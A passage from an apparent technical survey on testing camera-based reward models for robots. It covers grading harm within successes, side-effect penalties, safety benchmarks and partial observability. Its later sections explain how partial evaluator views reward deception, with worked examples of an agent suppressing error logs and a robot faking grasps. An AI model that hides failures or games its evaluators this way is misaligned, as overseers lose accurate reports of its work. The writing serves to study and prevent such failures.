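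The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that a shortage of failures caused the errors. It did not compare failure videos with an equal number of successful ones. Any scored example from the same task shows the model the camera angle, the objects and the scale that people use, and this alone might improve its ranking. On the hardest tasks, accuracy rose only when the failure examples came with scores selected partly using human preferences. The model may have needed guidance on how much to deduct for a fault more than it needed examples of faults. Guan's written accounts suggest another possible cause, since in them the model could say which behaviour was bad but mostly failed to detect it.

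These explanations are compatible, and more recordings of failures could well help with the problem each one describes. A more precise experiment would train two copies of a reward model, one with extra successes and one with the same number of extra failures, and test both on pairs of recordings that reach the same end state in different ways.

### Grading successes

Two projects from 2026 grade how well a robot succeeded. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,301 recordings of 15 kinds of robot from 23 sources and noted what went wrong during each task. Of the successful executions, 39% included some harm (such as a drop, collision or spill), a repeated attempt at a step, or both, none of which is included in a success label.

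Their score runs from 0 to 5. Leaving aside its upper and lower limits, it is

$$s=B-H-R-u$$

The base $B$ is 5 for a completed task and $4p$ for an incomplete one, where $p$ is the share of subtasks achieved. The harm penalty $H$ is 0.5 if the worst event was minor and 2 if it was severe. The penalty $R$ is 0.5 for one or two repeated attempts and 1 for more. The term $u$ is 1 if the robot has failed and can no longer recover on its own. A robot that drops a ring on the table, picks it up again and finishes the task scores $5-0.5-0.5=4$.

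Two people who compared 200 pairs of recordings agreed with the score 80% of the time on average and with each other 88% of the time. Some disagreements arose because they had overlooked a brief collision or repeated attempt, and others reflected different standards. When RoboArena's evaluators considered two successes equally good, the score matched their judgment only 35% of the time, mostly because it deducted points for minor faults they had not penalized. People who build pairs with the same end state must also decide beforehand which faults make an execution unacceptable.

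RoboGrade also shows how much of a reward model's agreement with people comes from recognising the outcome. A reviewer ranked 10 to 15 executions of each of three tasks from best to worst. Across all executions, the reward model Robometer had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the reviewer, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among successes alone, the correlation fell to 0.22. RoboReward, another reward model, fell from 0.41 to 0.22. Counting repeated attempts gave 0.78. The sample is small, but the result is relevant to Tian's explanation because Robometer's training data included failed executions. A model learns little about the difference between placing a bowl gently and dropping it from executions in which the robot never picks it up.

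General VLMs had similar trouble when the group asked eleven of them to grade the recordings. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall. It scored 90% on whether the task was complete, but only 57% on the severity of harm and 58% on the number of repeated attempts. These figures average the accuracy for each category, so random guessing among the three levels of harm would score 33%. The model correctly labelled over 93% of the harmless recordings, but only 34% of those with severe harm. GPT-4V had invented faults in 2024, whereas this much newer model mostly overlooked real ones, although the two studies used different prompts and recordings.

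Part of the gap may come from missing evidence. Claude received 32 frames from each camera, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which produced the reference labels, could request close-ups and extra frames. It requested extra frames in 60% of the executions. People then reviewed half of the labels. The scoring was also strict, because a harm label counted only if the model being tested placed the events at about the right time.

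Accurate grades of how a task was done are useful for training. Navasardyan and colleagues trained policies to imitate recorded executions of a simulated task, putting objects in a basket. A policy trained on about 12,000 frames from randomly chosen successful executions caused harm in 40% of its test runs. A policy trained on the same amount of footage from the highest-scoring executions caused harm in 32% and succeeded more often. With four times as much footage, the difference in harm shrank to about two percentage points. The grades came from the simulator's record of contacts and positions, so the experiment does not show that a VLM can supply accurate ones.

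Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, take a different approach, which needs only a progress score. "PRM" stands for process reward model, which here means a model that estimates progress throughout an execution. They plot the score over time and grade the shape of the curve. If $p_t$ is the progress at frame $t$, their measure of lost progress is

$$\text{regret}=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(\max_{k\le t}p_k-p_t\right)$$

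which is the average distance below the best progress so far. A second measure, efficiency, divides the net gain in progress by the total of all rises and falls, then multiplies the result by the final progress. A third counts how often progress stalls.

These measures can rank policies differently from a success rate. In a simulated task of handing over a microphone, one policy reached full progress in 44% of its attempts and another in all of them. But in successful attempts, the less reliable policy was more efficient, scoring 94.9 out of 100 against 84.5. Ji and colleagues suggest that the less reliable policy does well when everything goes to plan but recovers poorly from mistakes.

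The curve cannot show harm that the progress score ignores. Ji and colleagues prove that regret is zero exactly when the curve never falls. Suppose a robot's progress is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1, and the lid hits the bowl at 0.6. Its regret is 0 and its efficiency is 1, the best possible values. A second robot briefly loosens its grip to get a better hold and touches nothing else, with progress of 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 1. Its regret is 0.04 and its efficiency is about 0.71, so it gets a worse grade than the robot that hit the bowl. In Tian's recordings, scores also rose through the accident.

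Ji and colleagues tested progress models on 1,800 pairs of moments, asking whether the second moment was closer to the goal. Robo-Dopamine was right 83% of the time, compared with 66% for Gemini 3 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.2. The pairs came from stretches of steady progress, so the test measures whether the curve moves in the right direction, not whether it reflects how carefully the task was done. A follow-up, *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), used whole stretches of video and included setbacks such as dropped objects. With its best settings, Robo-Dopamine recognised 92% of rising progress but only 50% of falling progress, so even a fault that undoes part of the task may not lower the curve.

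### Faults that leave no visible trace

All of these tests rely on somebody, or some model, seeing the fault in a video. How likely that is depends on the fault:

| Fault | What a video can show | What may hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a bowl that lands upright | The fall and the bounce | Both can happen between two sampled frames |
| Bumping an object that settles back | The contact and the wobble | The arm may block the view |
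| Grasping an object several times | The gripper leaving and returning | A blocked view or long gaps between frames |
| Squeezing too hard | A dent in a loaf of bread | A glass jar does not dent |
| Forcing a cabinet door open | A jerk of the door | The damage is inside the hinge |

A model can miss brief events that fall between frames. If it receives 32 evenly spaced frames from a one-minute execution, the frames are about 1.9 seconds apart, and a contact lasting 0.3 seconds has about a 15% chance of appearing in one. Using more frames would raise that chance, but it would not help detect a fault that looks normal in every frame.

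Camera images often don't show excessive force. Guan and colleagues note that damage to the cabinet hinge may not be noticeable at first, and suggest that sound and the robot's own sensors would reveal more about contact. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks that depend on contact, includes taking a single utensil out of a bin, where a robot can hit the bin with excessive force. In another task, the view from the wrist camera can leave it unclear whether a charger is fully plugged in.

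VLMs have trouble with contact even when they only have to judge whether a task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts. The detectors did very well when an object's motion showed the outcome, but performed close to chance when success depended on making contact. None exceeded 60% on contact-heavy assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, so using them as a reward would mean rewarding the robot for contact that nobody could verify.

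A camera can capture the effect of force if something bends. *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) estimates grip force from how a gripper deforms on camera, and in the conditions tested its estimates were more accurate than those based on the motor's current. A designer who cares about gentle handling could choose a softer gripper and keep it in view, though the reward model would still have to learn how the bending relates to force.

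Labels made from video also miss harm that the camera does not show. RoboGrade's annotators could not have recorded a hidden crack in a hinge, for example, so the true share of successes with some harm may be higher than 39%. A designer who can measure force on a test robot can use those measurements to label extra same-end-state pairs, in which one execution was too forceful but both videos look alike. A camera-based reward should score about 0.5 on these pairs. If it scores much higher, the videos probably differ in something else, such as speed or lighting, and that difference may also have inflated the result on the other pairs.

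## Testing for side effects on the surroundings

The same-end-state test leaves out executions whose damage is still visible when the robot stops. Suppose a robot puts the mug in the sink, and on the way its elbow pushes a vase to the edge of the counter, where it stays. As with the spilled nuts, a late frame shows the change, but the instruction doesn't mention it.

### Why a goal leaves the rest of the room unscored

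Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split a reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in the environment. Designers usually get the task part roughly right, because they built the robot for that task. The second part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, so designers are much more likely to leave something out. Lindner and colleagues connect this to the frame problem in classical AI, the difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, quote an earlier warning that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". An agent with such an objective may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

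The cosine reward shows how this works with images. Take two final frames that differ only in where the vase stands, and let $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{s}'$ be their normalised image vectors. With $\mathbf{g}$ as the normalised vector of the goal sentence, moving the vase changes the reward by

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}'-\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{s}'-\mathbf{s})$$

The reward falls only if moving the vase makes the picture a worse match for "a mug in the sink", and there is little reason to expect that. If the vase leaves the frame, the match may even improve, because the picture then contains less besides the mug and the sink.

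The designer can add "and the vase is standing where it was" to the sentence. This can lower the score if the vase is moved or knocked over, but it doesn't cover the other objects in the kitchen. Naming an object also doesn't guarantee a penalty, as the example of the lid striking the bowl showed.

### A change compared with what?

A side effect can only be identified by comparing the scene with some other state, which researchers call the baseline. In the general form that Lindner and colleagues use, the agent receives

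$$R(s_t)=R_{\text{spec}}(s_t)-\lambda\, d(s_t,b_t)$$

where $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer wrote, $b_t$ is the baseline state at time $t$, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_t$ has moved from it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Three baselines are common, and each has a known way of going wrong.

The simplest baseline for measuring side effects is the starting state, the room as the robot found it, but rooms also change on their own. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square. With most penalties based on the starting state, it also takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it, because an eaten dish can never return to its starting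 condition. The researchers call this interference.

The inaction baseline avoids that problem by comparing the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But the agent's task might be to rescue a vase from a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then end the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

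Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. Under this stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt and gains nothing by putting it back. But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break whatever the agent did. The usual remedy is to simulate both branches further ahead, with the agent doing nothing after the first step. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of these methods, points out that someone must then ensure the simulated window is long enough.

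*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a flaw that the stepwise baseline has even with a long window. An agent going shopping opens the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to the inaction baseline, two years after they had favoured the stepwise one.

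Lindner and colleagues consider the matter unsettled. They argue that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something the agent did only as a means, such as opening the door, and undesirable when it undoes the point of the task, such as saving the vase. Neither inaction baseline makes that distinction. Both also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car on a motorway. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, doing nothing on a winding road always ends in a crash, so the stepwise baseline doesn't penalise the driver for spilling coffee in the car.

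### Measuring the size of a change

The distance $d$ has to be chosen as carefully as the baseline. One early idea was to penalise the agent for making the baseline state unreachable. Any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

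$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $s$ in the set $S$, compared with the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

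In a simple kitchen example with four states, the mug is on the counter or in the sink, and the vase is whole or broken. The robot can move the mug either way and can break the vase, but cannot mend it. With $\gamma_r=1$, a state counts as 1 if the robot can still reach it and 0 if it cannot. If the robot had done nothing, it could reach all four states. If it completes the task without breaking the vase, it can still reach all four, so the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is $(1+1+0+0)/4=0.5$.

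With $\gamma_r=0.9$ and one step for each change, the penalties become 0.475 for the broken vase and 0.0475 for the clean execution, which is now penalized because the mug is one step away from where it would have been. This small penalty recurs at every step, and the robot can stop it by taking the mug back out of the sink once it has the reward, so offsetting occurs again.

Turner and colleagues measure how an action affects the agent's ability to do other things. Their method, attainable utility preservation, needs a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. For each of them, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the discounted total that the agent could still collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The agent's reward is

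$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose the auxiliary tasks are putting flowers in the vase and wiping the counter, worth 6 and 4 if the robot waits. Going straight ahead breaks the vase, so the values become 0 and 4, and the fraction is $6/10=0.6$. Stepping around the vase leaves 5.8 and 4, because the robot ends up slightly further from the flowers, and the fraction is 0.02. If the direct route pays 1, the detour pays 0.95 and $\lambda$ is 0.67, the direct route nets about 0.60 and the detour about 0.94.

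The absolute value also penalizes the agent for becoming more able to do things. Turner and colleagues chose this because disabling its off-switch would greatly improve an agent's prospects on almost every task. They tried the method in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary learning agent got three of the five wrong. The full method got all five right with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and in a simpler version five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects. However, setting $\lambda$ above 1 kept the agent from ever finishing its task.

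The two measures do not match everyday ideas of tidiness. Relative reachability with $\gamma_r=1$ gives no penalty for pushing a vase to the edge of the counter, because the robot could push it back, but a householder may still object to finding it there.

### What a camera reward lacks

Neither formula can be computed from just the instruction and images that a vision-language reward receives. Relative reachability needs a list of the possible states and the number of steps between every pair. Krakovna and colleagues say that its exact form is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world. They also used a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation needs an action that amounts to doing nothing and a learned value function for each auxiliary task. To catch delayed effects, it also needs a model of the world.

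The camera also records only what happened when the robot acted. It cannot record the inaction baseline, which is how the kitchen would have been if the robot had done nothing. The first frame shows the starting state, which is the same as the inaction baseline in a room where only the robot moves things. If a person or a cat is in the room, the two can differ.

To judge side effects, a reward needs at least one frame from before the robot moved. In the last frame alone, a vase near the edge of the counter looks the same whether the robot pushed it there or it was already there, so both executions get the same score. Shards on the floor are stronger evidence of a side effect, but they could also have been there from the start.

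Subtracting one frame from the other doesn't isolate side effects, because it also picks up the mug's intended move and the movement of the robot's arm and its shadow. Lindner and colleagues describe the general problem. If the description of the world is too detailed, every action produces a large deviation, and the agent either does nothing or needs a penalty so weak that it allows real damage. A person or a model has to decide which differences count.

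### What robot benchmarks count as harm

People who test robot policies in simulation have had to make that decision, and several 2026 benchmarks now report harm separately from success. Most of the policies they test are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) gives the plainest definition of a side effect. It counts a collision when any object other than the target moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or when the robot presses on the furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons. A success without a collision is a "hard success". The 80 household tasks, for a two-armed robot, take place in four furnished rooms. The cluttered version of each task adds 6 to 15 objects to the space that the arm passes through in a normal demonstration,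 so the robot has to steer around them.

Clutter mostly led to collisions with objects. The robot disturbed an object in 3% of attempts in clean rooms and in 27% to 37% of attempts in cluttered ones, while collisions with furniture hardly changed. Most of the drop in performance came with the first six extra objects.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses safety rules for 200 simulated tasks in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or what must come first. For example, nothing may topple, and the robot must close a jar before lifting it. A small automaton checks each rule at every step against the simulator's record of positions and contacts, without using a learned model. Each attempt counts as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. The benchmark also records whether the robot ever touched a relevant object. Three policies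 not yet trained on the benchmark's demonstrations appeared safe in 78% to 83% of attempts, but in at least half of those safe attempts the robot never touched anything.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks designed so that the most direct way to finish each one is unsafe but a safe way exists. In one, a robot has to move a coffee can to a plate, but the can is holding up a bottle. If the robot picks up the can straight away, the bottle falls, but the task still counts as a success because the can reaches the plate. The tasks cover hazards present before the robot starts, unsafe movements along the way and unstable placements at the end. After each success, the simulation runs for another five seconds with the arm held still to show whether anything slides or falls.

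The table gives the success rate, the rate of safe success and the share of successes that broke a safety rule. The RoboPRO figures are for cluttered rooms, and the ManiGuard figures are for policies trained on its demonstrations and tested without changes to scene or wording.

| Benchmark | Policy | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPRO | π0.5 | 61% | 48% | 21% |
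| RoboPRO | π0 | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| RoboPRO | X-VLA | 40% | 28% | 30% |
| ManiGuard | π0.5 | 31.8% | 29.8% | 6% |
| ManiGuard | π0 | 32.0% | 27.0% | 16% |
| ManiGuard | GR00T N1.6 | 19.7% | 15.5% | 21% |
| ManiGuard | SmolVLA | 9.5% | 7.5% | 21% |
| SafeStage | Cosmos3 | 52.2% | 15.1% | 71% |
| SafeStage | π0.5 | 41.3% | 11.4% | 72% |
| SafeStage | GR00T N1.7 | 10.6% | 2.2% | 79% |

The policy π0.5 appears in all three, and the unsafe share of its successes ranges from 6% to 72%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. Luo and colleagues built a trap into every task and did no extra training on them, so their figures are a poor guide to how often a robot would do harm in an ordinary kitchen. ManiGuard's figure is low because no policy broke a rule in its 55 tasks of fetching an object from among tableware, which produced 132 of π0.5's 191 successes. In the other five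 kinds of task, 12 of π0.5's 59 successes were unsafe (20%), as were 25 of GR00T N1.6's 33.

The rules differ as well. ManiGuard and SafeStage count harm to the target object and steps in the wrong order as violations, so not every violation is a side effect. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing benchmarks without changing their tasks. It allows a bystander object to move by only 5 mm, so a cup that moves by 7 mm breaks its rules but not those of Li and colleagues. It switches off any rule that a task requires the robot to break, so tilting a bottle is allowed when it has to go into a wine rack. On 18 kinds of kitchen task, nine policies broke at least one rule in between 38% and 56% of their successes, though the rules also covered problems such as excessive force and the robot hitting itself.

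*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran the top two entries from a household-task competition on 20 of its tasks and found that counting safety violations lowered their scores by up to 35%. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) describes the same omission in robot navigation, where the standard measures cover arrival, efficiency and closeness to a reference route but not collisions.

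All of these figures describe policies. The benchmarks compute them without a vision-language reward, using the simulator's internal state, which gives every object's position and every contact force. The figures show how much harm a success label can miss, and a reward that only recognised success would miss the same amount. They don't show whether a particular visual reward does better, but the benchmarks could be used to test that.

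### Turning the benchmarks into a test of a reward

The designer needs three groups of recordings from the same tasks: successes without a violation, successes with one, and failures without one. The simulator's record sorts them. The reward model then scores all of them from the camera views it would have in use, and the designer compares the average scores $\bar R$ of the three groups:

$$g=\frac{\bar R_{\text{clean success}}-\bar R_{\text{unsafe success}}}{\bar R_{\text{clean success}}-\bar R_{\text{clean failure}}}$$

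A $g$ of 0 means the side effect doesn't lower the score, and a $g$ of 1 means it lowers the score as much as failing the task does. For example, averages of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.40 give $g=0.02/0.52\approx0.04$, so breaking the vase would lower the score about 4% as much as leaving the mug on the counter. The designer has to decide what $g$ should be. For a vase it might well be above 1, since most people would rather put the mug in the sink themselves than have the vase broken. If $g$ is near 0, the score gives a policy little reason to be careful, but only training can show whether the policy learns to disturb the wrong object.

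The comparison should stay within one task and one policy, because hard tasks produce both more collisions and lower scores. Li and colleagues provide enough data for this. They ran each policy 20 times on each task in clutter, and π0.5 had about ten clean successes and two or three with a collision per task, or roughly 200 successes with a collision in all. Peng and colleagues' main test of the same policy yields only 12 unsafe successes, too few for a useful average.

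Unsafe successes may also differ from clean ones in ways other than the damage. A robot that hits things may move faster or take a more direct path, and the reward may respond to that instead. In a simulator, the designer can change the vase alone by taking the last frame of a clean success, moving the vase by 1 cm, 5 cm or 20 cm, or laying it on its side, and rendering the frame again. The model then scores each version along with the same first frame. Only the vase differs between versions, so any change in the score comes from the vase. Changing the lighting slightly shows how much the score varies when nothing relevant has changed.

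Some displacements may be too small for any model to detect. If an image 224 pixels wide covers 1.5 metres of counter, 1 cm is about one and a half pixels. The designer should report $g$ separately for nudged, toppled and broken objects, or a large number of harmless nudges will hide how the reward changes when a vase breaks.

People can see most of the violations in these recordings. Luo and colleagues showed reviewers 240 rendered videos, each with its safety requirement but without the automatic verdict. The reviewers agreed with 96% of the violations that the simulator had flagged, and the simulator had flagged 99% of the ones they found. If a reward model scores such videos the same as clean successes, and its cameras show what the reviewers saw, the fault is probably in the model rather than the images. However, the reviewers knew what to look for, so the designer might score the videos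 twice, with and without the requirement in the instruction. If $g$ is low without the requirement and rises with it, this suggests that the original instruction was incomplete. Executions whose damage no camera shows belong in a separate test.

Value-order correlation, a common check on progress models that Tian and colleagues describe, cannot replace this comparison because it only measures whether a model's scores rise in the same order as the frames of an expert video.

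The designer can use simulated recordings to test how a reward scores a toppled vase, but not to estimate how often a real robot will topple one. Peng and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts in each of 12 matched conditions. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The same kinds of accident happened in both, but at different frequencies.

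The test also needs recordings of changes for which the robot should not lose points. A person might take the vase away while the robot is working, or the task might be to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A reward that deducts points for every difference between the first and last frames would do well on all the vase examples above, but it would also penalise the robot when somebody picks up their own vase. A policy trained on that reward could learn to stop them.

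## Testing what happens when the camera misses the decisive state

A robot in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. People, rather than a VLM, watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in each pair that came closer to the goal, and the robot trained on a reward function fitted to their choices.

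People know what a grasp looks like, but on video a gripper in front of an object looked much like a gripper around it, so the fault was not simply poor judgement. OpenAI dealt with the problem without changing the evaluators, by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

### Out of frame, hidden or invisible

The three kinds of off-camera state call for different checks.

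The decisive state may be out of frame, like the glass that stood behind the first camera in the mug example. With a fixed camera, a designer can find the areas out of view before the robot moves by walking around the room while watching the live video. A camera on the robot's wrist has no fixed blind area, so the designer has to go through recordings.

Something such as a fridge door or the robot's own arm may hide the decisive state from the camera. Whether it is hidden can change from moment to moment, and the policy partly controls this, as the 2017 robot showed. Recordings made before training may therefore understate how often the arm will block the view after training.

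Some facts are invisible to any ordinary camera, such as the heat of a hob ring that no longer glows or the tightness of a screw. A tester needs a thermometer or a torque wrench to check them. Before putting a fact in this group, designers should consider whether a different view would reveal it. A crack in the underside of a mug is hidden while the mug stands in the sink, but a camera would show it if the robot turned the mug over.

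### What an evaluator with a partial view rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues set out a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, first released in February 2024. Their evaluators compare executions but receive only the evidence $E(\tau)$ from each execution $\tau$. From it they form a belief $B(\tau'\mid E(\tau))$, a probability for every execution $\tau'$ that might have taken place. Let $G(\tau)$ be the true return, the discounted total reward that $\tau$ deserves by the evaluators' own standards. Since they cannot see everything, they judge $\tau$ by the average return under their belief:

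$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid E(\tau))}\left[G(\tau')\right]$$

The usual learning algorithm assumes that the evaluators saw everything, so it mistakes $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the true return. With enough comparisons, and evidence that follows from the execution without random noise, the policy ends up maximising

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\right]\quad\text{instead of}\quad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

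This is an optimistic model of people, who are less consistent than the theory assumes.

An evaluator can overestimate an execution by $\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ or underestimate it by $\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Write $\overline{O}(\pi)$ and $\overline{U}(\pi)$ for the average overestimate and underestimate under a policy $\pi$. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one:

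- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\overline{O}$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and evaluators overrate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\overline{U}$ and a lower $J$. It gives up true return so that evaluators underrate it less. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

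Neither definition requires any intention on the robot's part.

They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training on partial evidence leads to the wrong policy. The core of the argument is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\overline{O}(\pi)-\overline{U}(\pi)$$

Suppose training selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but has a lower true return. The gap between apparent and true return is then larger for the selected policy. Since this gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, the selected policy must have either a higher average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower average underestimate, which is overjustification.

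### A hidden error message

One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. A software agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a program that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally or add an option that suppresses error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. The agent's reward is 1 for installing the driver and 10 for installing CUDA. A failure that shows in the log reduces the reward by 5, and a concealed one reduces it by 6.

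Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator assigns equal probability to the agent having stopped there and to it having concealed a failure. The returns in these two cases are 1 and −5, so the average is $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$.

| What happened | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
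| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Installing CUDA without suppressing errors yields $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-4)=3.5$, and the evaluator expects the same. Suppressing errors yields $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-5)=3.0$, but the evaluator expects $0.5\times11+0.5\times(-2)=4.5$. Training therefore selects the policy that suppresses errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation.

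A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. With these numbers, the normal installation looks better once the evaluator puts the chance of a concealed failure above 5/6. But suspicion can also lead training to select a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but the evaluator now estimates its return as $0.9\times(-5)+0.1\times1=-4.4$. Trying openly yields $0.1\times11+0.9\times(-4)=-2.5$, which the evaluator estimates correctly, while it estimates −2.86 for trying with errors suppressed. Training therefore selects the open attempt, and the agent loses 3.5 in true return merely to show that it concealed nothing, which is called overjustification. A robot might similarly hold the fridge door open so that the milk is clearly visible to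 the camera, while the fridge warms up.

### When knowing the evaluator's belief helps

A learning algorithm might do better if it accounted for what the evaluators believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the 2017 robot. If the designers know that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping and reward grasping in future.

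This works only if the feedback identifies the true return. The feedback can't distinguish two return functions if their averages under the evaluator's belief are the same for every possible piece of evidence. That happens in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log with and without the suppressing option. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their values, which is 10. The true values, 10 and 10, fit that average, but so do 0 for a normal success and 20 for a success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors. When Lang and colleagues gave a learner the evaluator's exact belief for the 50% case above, it still suppressed errors.

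In their other example, the missing value can be calculated. An agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message when it installs successfully. If the log ends after Python, the agent either stopped or installed NumPy quietly. Feedback on the other possible logs determines the value of stopping. Suppose that value is 1 and the evaluator, 90% sure that NumPy is there, rates the silent log at 5.5. The value $x$ of a quiet success then satisfies $0.9x+0.1\times1=5.5$, so $x=6$. A learner given the evaluator's belief found the best policy in both settings they tried, while a learner that ignored the belief found it in neither. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return.

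Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs about features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, because people don't hold probabilities for whole sequences of events. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, across everything they might observe, span (in the mathematical sense) the combinations of features that can occur. If nothing an evaluator sees makes them suspect a cracked mug, their feedback contains no information about how bad a crack would be. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to work out what evaluators believe, but they offer no experiment.

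A perfect model of the evaluator's belief would show how much the evaluator values a real grasp, but to reward real grasps, the training system also has to know when one has happened. In the theory, the inferred return applies to the true sequence of states, which a simulator can supply. A camera-based reward model in a kitchen has only the images, so it still gives a real and a fake grasp the same score if their images are the same.

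### From human evaluators to VLMs

The theory describes people, so applying it to VLMs is an inference, but the set-up is similar enough to make it reasonable. *I-FailSense* (2025), a study of VLMs that detect failed robot executions, treats the robot's cameras as a function that returns a partial observation of the state, and the detector has to judge success from a sequence of those observations. A reward computed from images is likewise a function of the observations, so a policy trained on it maximises an average of the same form as $J_{\text{obs}}$. The argument about over- and underestimates also holds for any such score if it is on the same scale as the true return.

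The belief may not transfer, because nothing guarantees that a VLM's score reflects a consistent view of what the camera doesn't show. *MARVL* (2026), which proposes a reward for robot manipulation, reports that VLM-based rewards are highly sensitive to the camera's perspective, so the score may change even between two views that show the same decisive fact. VLMs also misread states that the camera shows clearly. An inflated score can come from missing evidence, misreading or both, and separating them takes an experiment that varies the view of the same execution.

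### The same execution from different cameras

Liang and colleagues ran this experiment with the 1,117 robot videos they had labelled for RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark released in November 2026. The videos cover 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras recording each execution. The failures, retries and recoveries came from the robots' learned policies and were not staged.

The labels for what happened are separate from those for what each view shows, so a placement that the wrist camera misses still counts if the front camera shows it. The view is sufficient for judging the task in 715 videos, partial in 374 and insufficient in 28.

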